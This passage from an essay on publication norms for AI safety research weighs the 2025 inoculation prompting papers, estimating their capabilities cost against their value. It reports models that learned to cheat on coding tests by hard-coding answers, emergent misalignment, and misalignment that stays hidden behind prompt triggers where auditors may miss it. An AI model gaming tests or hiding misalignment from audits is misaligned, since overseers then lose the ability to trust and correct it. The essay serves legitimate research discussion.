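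#### Nanda and Soares

Hobbhahn and Chan's post includes opinions from other researchers, among them Nanda, who argued against secrecy. He considers publication norms less important than the choice of what to work on. If publishing a result would do harm, he thinks the researcher should probably have worked on something with a clearer benefit for safety. Stephen Casper similarly wrote that it may often be good to avoid work that is too risky to publish.

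Nanda wants interpretability to be a large field that includes academics who are excited about capabilities, so he accepts that "do no harm" is too high a standard. He would still ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thinks that trying to predict indirect effects, such as what someone might later build on a basic insight, is too hard and paralyses people.

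Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He would like people from many organisations to form a network, share freely within it, and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. He conceded that working in private slows research, and in 2023 he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expects the field to stumble on serious capability gains on the way to becoming good enough to help with alignment, so he thinks it will have to start working in private before it finds them.

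One person replied to Soares that interpretability may improve the way software does, through thousands of small contributions by its users. They would accept capabilities being six months further ahead if everyone could easily look inside their models. Closed sharing also hardly exists in practice. When asked how it would work beyond a single organisation, another advocate said they had mostly meant keeping results within one research group. Leake also wrote that there was no infrastructure for sharing research privately.

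Soares and Nanda both thought that interpretability had done little for capabilities so far, and that better tools would help capabilities as well as safety. They disagreed about whether to prepare for that by closing the field or growing it.

If the leading labs already use a method, sharing it with their staff through a closed network adds little risk but also little benefit. The network then mainly gives some outsiders access while keeping followers out. That makes sense if followers would mostly misuse the method and a handful of outsiders can do most of the useful research on it.

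### What inoculation prompting does

Two groups published papers on the same technique on the same day in October 2025, both with titles beginning *Inoculation Prompting*. The papers are a good test of the method described here because the technique is useful to anyone who trains models and a leading lab was involved.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained small open-weight models on flawed examples. In one experiment, every example was a coding solution that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown. Normally a model trained on such data learns to cheat. The researchers added an instruction to each training prompt that asked for this kind of cheating, then tested the model without the instruction. It cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same data with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions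 they tried, it solved more problems than it had before training on these cheating solutions.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) gave the simplest demonstration of the effect in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the model always speaks Spanish, it learned to answer in English, but still often in capitals. They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment in all three settings they tested.

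Both groups explain the effect in roughly the same way. If the prompt already makes the model behave badly, training doesn't have to change the model much to fit the bad examples. The model learns to misbehave when asked, rather than in general.

The technique also has an obvious commercial use. A developer whose coding data is full of cheats would otherwise have to clean the data or write better tests, which Wichers and colleagues note can be expensive or infeasible. Adding a sentence to the prompts takes almost no work. The paper is a capabilities concern because the added sentence also did little damage to the skills the researchers wanted the models to learn.

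The method has limits. One prompt told the model to behave as though the user's answer was right, and the prompt became much less effective when "behave" was changed to "respond". Wichers and colleagues also warn that longer training sometimes weakens the effect and that some of the trained models became more willing to follow harmful requests. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from written examples, and left reinforcement learning to future work.

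### Who had it, and when

Other researchers had come close to the idea before October. The team that discovered emergent misalignment found that it didn't appear when the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. In July 2025 another group described a similar method that changes a model's internal activity during training instead of changing the training prompts.

The two groups behind the October papers worked separately. According to their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, they learned of each other too late to merge the projects, so they agreed on a shared name and release date. Less than a week later, a third team, which included some of Wichers's co-authors, published a version for reinforcement learning.

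Anthropic knew about the technique before publication. Wichers and Ebtekar did the work as Anthropic Fellows, in a research programme the company runs, and two Anthropic employees were among their advisers. The company's 16 October post about the work doesn't mention using the technique to train Claude. In a paper the following month, Anthropic researchers reported that inoculation could stop reward hacking (cheating on the training objective) from leading to broader misalignment, so they had probably begun testing the technique by October.

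Anthropic has disclosed that it uses inoculation prompting, but that doesn't show it was already training Claude this way when the papers came out. Neither paper says that OpenAI or Google was using the technique.

### The estimate

It is unclear whether Anthropic was using the technique in production for Claude, but this makes almost no difference here. Anthropic staff had advised on the work, so the company could have the method, results and code without publication, and the paper gave it almost nothing. If the leaders in October 2025 were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, their average gain was therefore about two-thirds of what OpenAI or Google would have gained.

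Each group could have excused its own paper by pointing to the other's, as two labs can do with RLHF. Since the groups coordinated their release, it is fairer to compare publishing both papers with publishing neither.

All the inputs below are guesses, in days except for the probability and the weight.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| u for OpenAI and Google | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| aL, if they lacked the technique | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
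| rL, if they already used it | 0 | 0.1 | – |
| aF | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| wF | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Capabilities cost, C | 0.08 | 0.57 | 3.2 |

The leaders' gain is small because the papers didn't test reinforcement learning, and because leading labs have the resources to fix bad tests and clean their data. Followers with badly flawed data might gain more. Suppose the technique would put such a company five days ahead, but it would have found the idea within a month anyway because several groups were close to it. If the better model makes its researchers 2% faster, the company keeps a gain of 0.6 days after that month. With a 5% chance of crossing a dangerous threshold during the month, the weighted gain is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.82 days, rounded up to one in the middle column. The high column is five days, which assumes the full lead lasts.

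The middle estimate is

0.6 × (2/3) × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.57

If no leader had known of the technique, the estimated capabilities cost would have been 0.7 days, so the discount is only about 19%. Even if we were certain that both OpenAI and Google were using the technique, the estimate would fall only to 0.44 days. Followers account for at least 70% of the cost in every column.

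If a day of head start takes a day of preparation away from each of a thousand safety researchers, the middle estimate of about half a day comes to 570 person-days in total, or a little over a year and a half of one person's time. The low estimate is less than three months and the high one almost nine years. To be worth publishing, the papers need to save the field at least that much work or prevent an equivalent amount of harm.

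### Which choice survives

Publishing the finding also meant publishing the method, because anyone who learns that asking for the bad behaviour during training prevents it later can try this the same afternoon. Wichers and colleagues also released their code, but withholding it would have done little to prevent this. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 through a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to the public, so others could try the technique without their own chips.

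Delaying publication would have gained little time, because both groups would have had to agree to it, and so would the team that published the reinforcement-learning version days later. A six-month embargo would also have slowed anyone trying to find out where the technique fails.

A trusted circle would have faced the same problem of keeping several teams quiet. It would also have excluded the people who replied to the announcement, whose questions improved the work. One reader suspected that using these prompts on clean data would teach a model to ignore instructions. One of Wichers's team ran more tests, found that this made models worse at following instructions in one setting but not in another, and added the result to the paper. The discussion also brought out a conflict between the two papers. Tan's group had found that a general instruction worked poorly when only half of the examples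 were bad, while Wichers's group had good results using one instruction on a half-and-half mixture. One of the researchers suggested follow-up experiments.

By late February 2026, ten other posts had linked to the announcement. One tested how hard it is to inoculate a model against misalignment, and another examined whether a different method works better. A link doesn't show that a post built on the technique, but work like this could plausibly add up to a year and a half of one person's time. *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan and colleagues, was also a poster at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, so it reached the widest of Hobbhahn and Chan's audiences.

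Dropping the work would have been the weakest choice for either group, since the other would have published anyway. Even if both had dropped it, earlier results suggested the technique so clearly that someone else would probably have found it soon.

Full publication is the best choice on the low and middle estimates. It is a closer call on the high estimate, but the five-day gain for followers depends on the idea otherwise staying hidden for a long time. Two groups found it at the same time, which is strong evidence that it would not have.

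The papers also help auditors. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in a model that had been inoculated against it. An auditor who tested such a model only with ordinary prompts might conclude that it was safe. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. If leading labs had been using inoculation prompting in secret, auditors would have needed the papers even more to know what to test for. The term bO in the formula for net benefit can therefore rise when the leaders already use a technique, even as the first term shrinks.

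The choice could have been different if finding the method had taken a year and a large computing budget, and nobody else had been close. Followers would have gained much more from the papers, so a delay or a closed network would have deserved serious thought, even if all three leaders already used the method.

### Common errors

Five errors turn up repeatedly in claims about prior use, and a reader can often spot them without knowing anything about the labs.

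| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Applying the discount to the whole estimate | The author multiplies a single number by 1 − u, and followers appear nowhere in the calculation |
| Taking one lab for all of them | The claim is about "the labs", but every source for it worked at the same one |
| Counting a shelved technique as used | Sources recall that a lab "tried" or "looked at" the method, and nobody can name a model trained with it |
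| Choosing *u* after deciding to publish | There is no written estimate from before the decision, and the author can't name a value that would have changed it |
| Announcing prior use as a defence | The paper mentions that leading labs use the technique, without citing a public disclosure |

The errors also compound. Someone who knew that Anthropic had inoculation prompting in October 2025 might have concluded that the leading labs all had it, and then that the papers did nothing to advance capabilities. Treating the other two leaders like Anthropic lowers the middle estimate from 0.57 days to 0.4, and applying the discount to followers as well lowers it to zero.

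An author can avoid choosing *u* to fit the decision by working out the estimate twice, with *u* at zero and at one. For OpenAI and Google, the middle column then gives 0.6 days at zero and 0.44 at one, and neither figure would change the choice about inoculation prompting. For the university researcher, the net benefit of publishing is nine units if no leader has the checking method and 2.7 if all of them do, so she should publish in both cases. Since her decision doesn't depend on prior use, she doesn't need to mention it in her paper, and followers won't learn from her that the leading labs think the method works.
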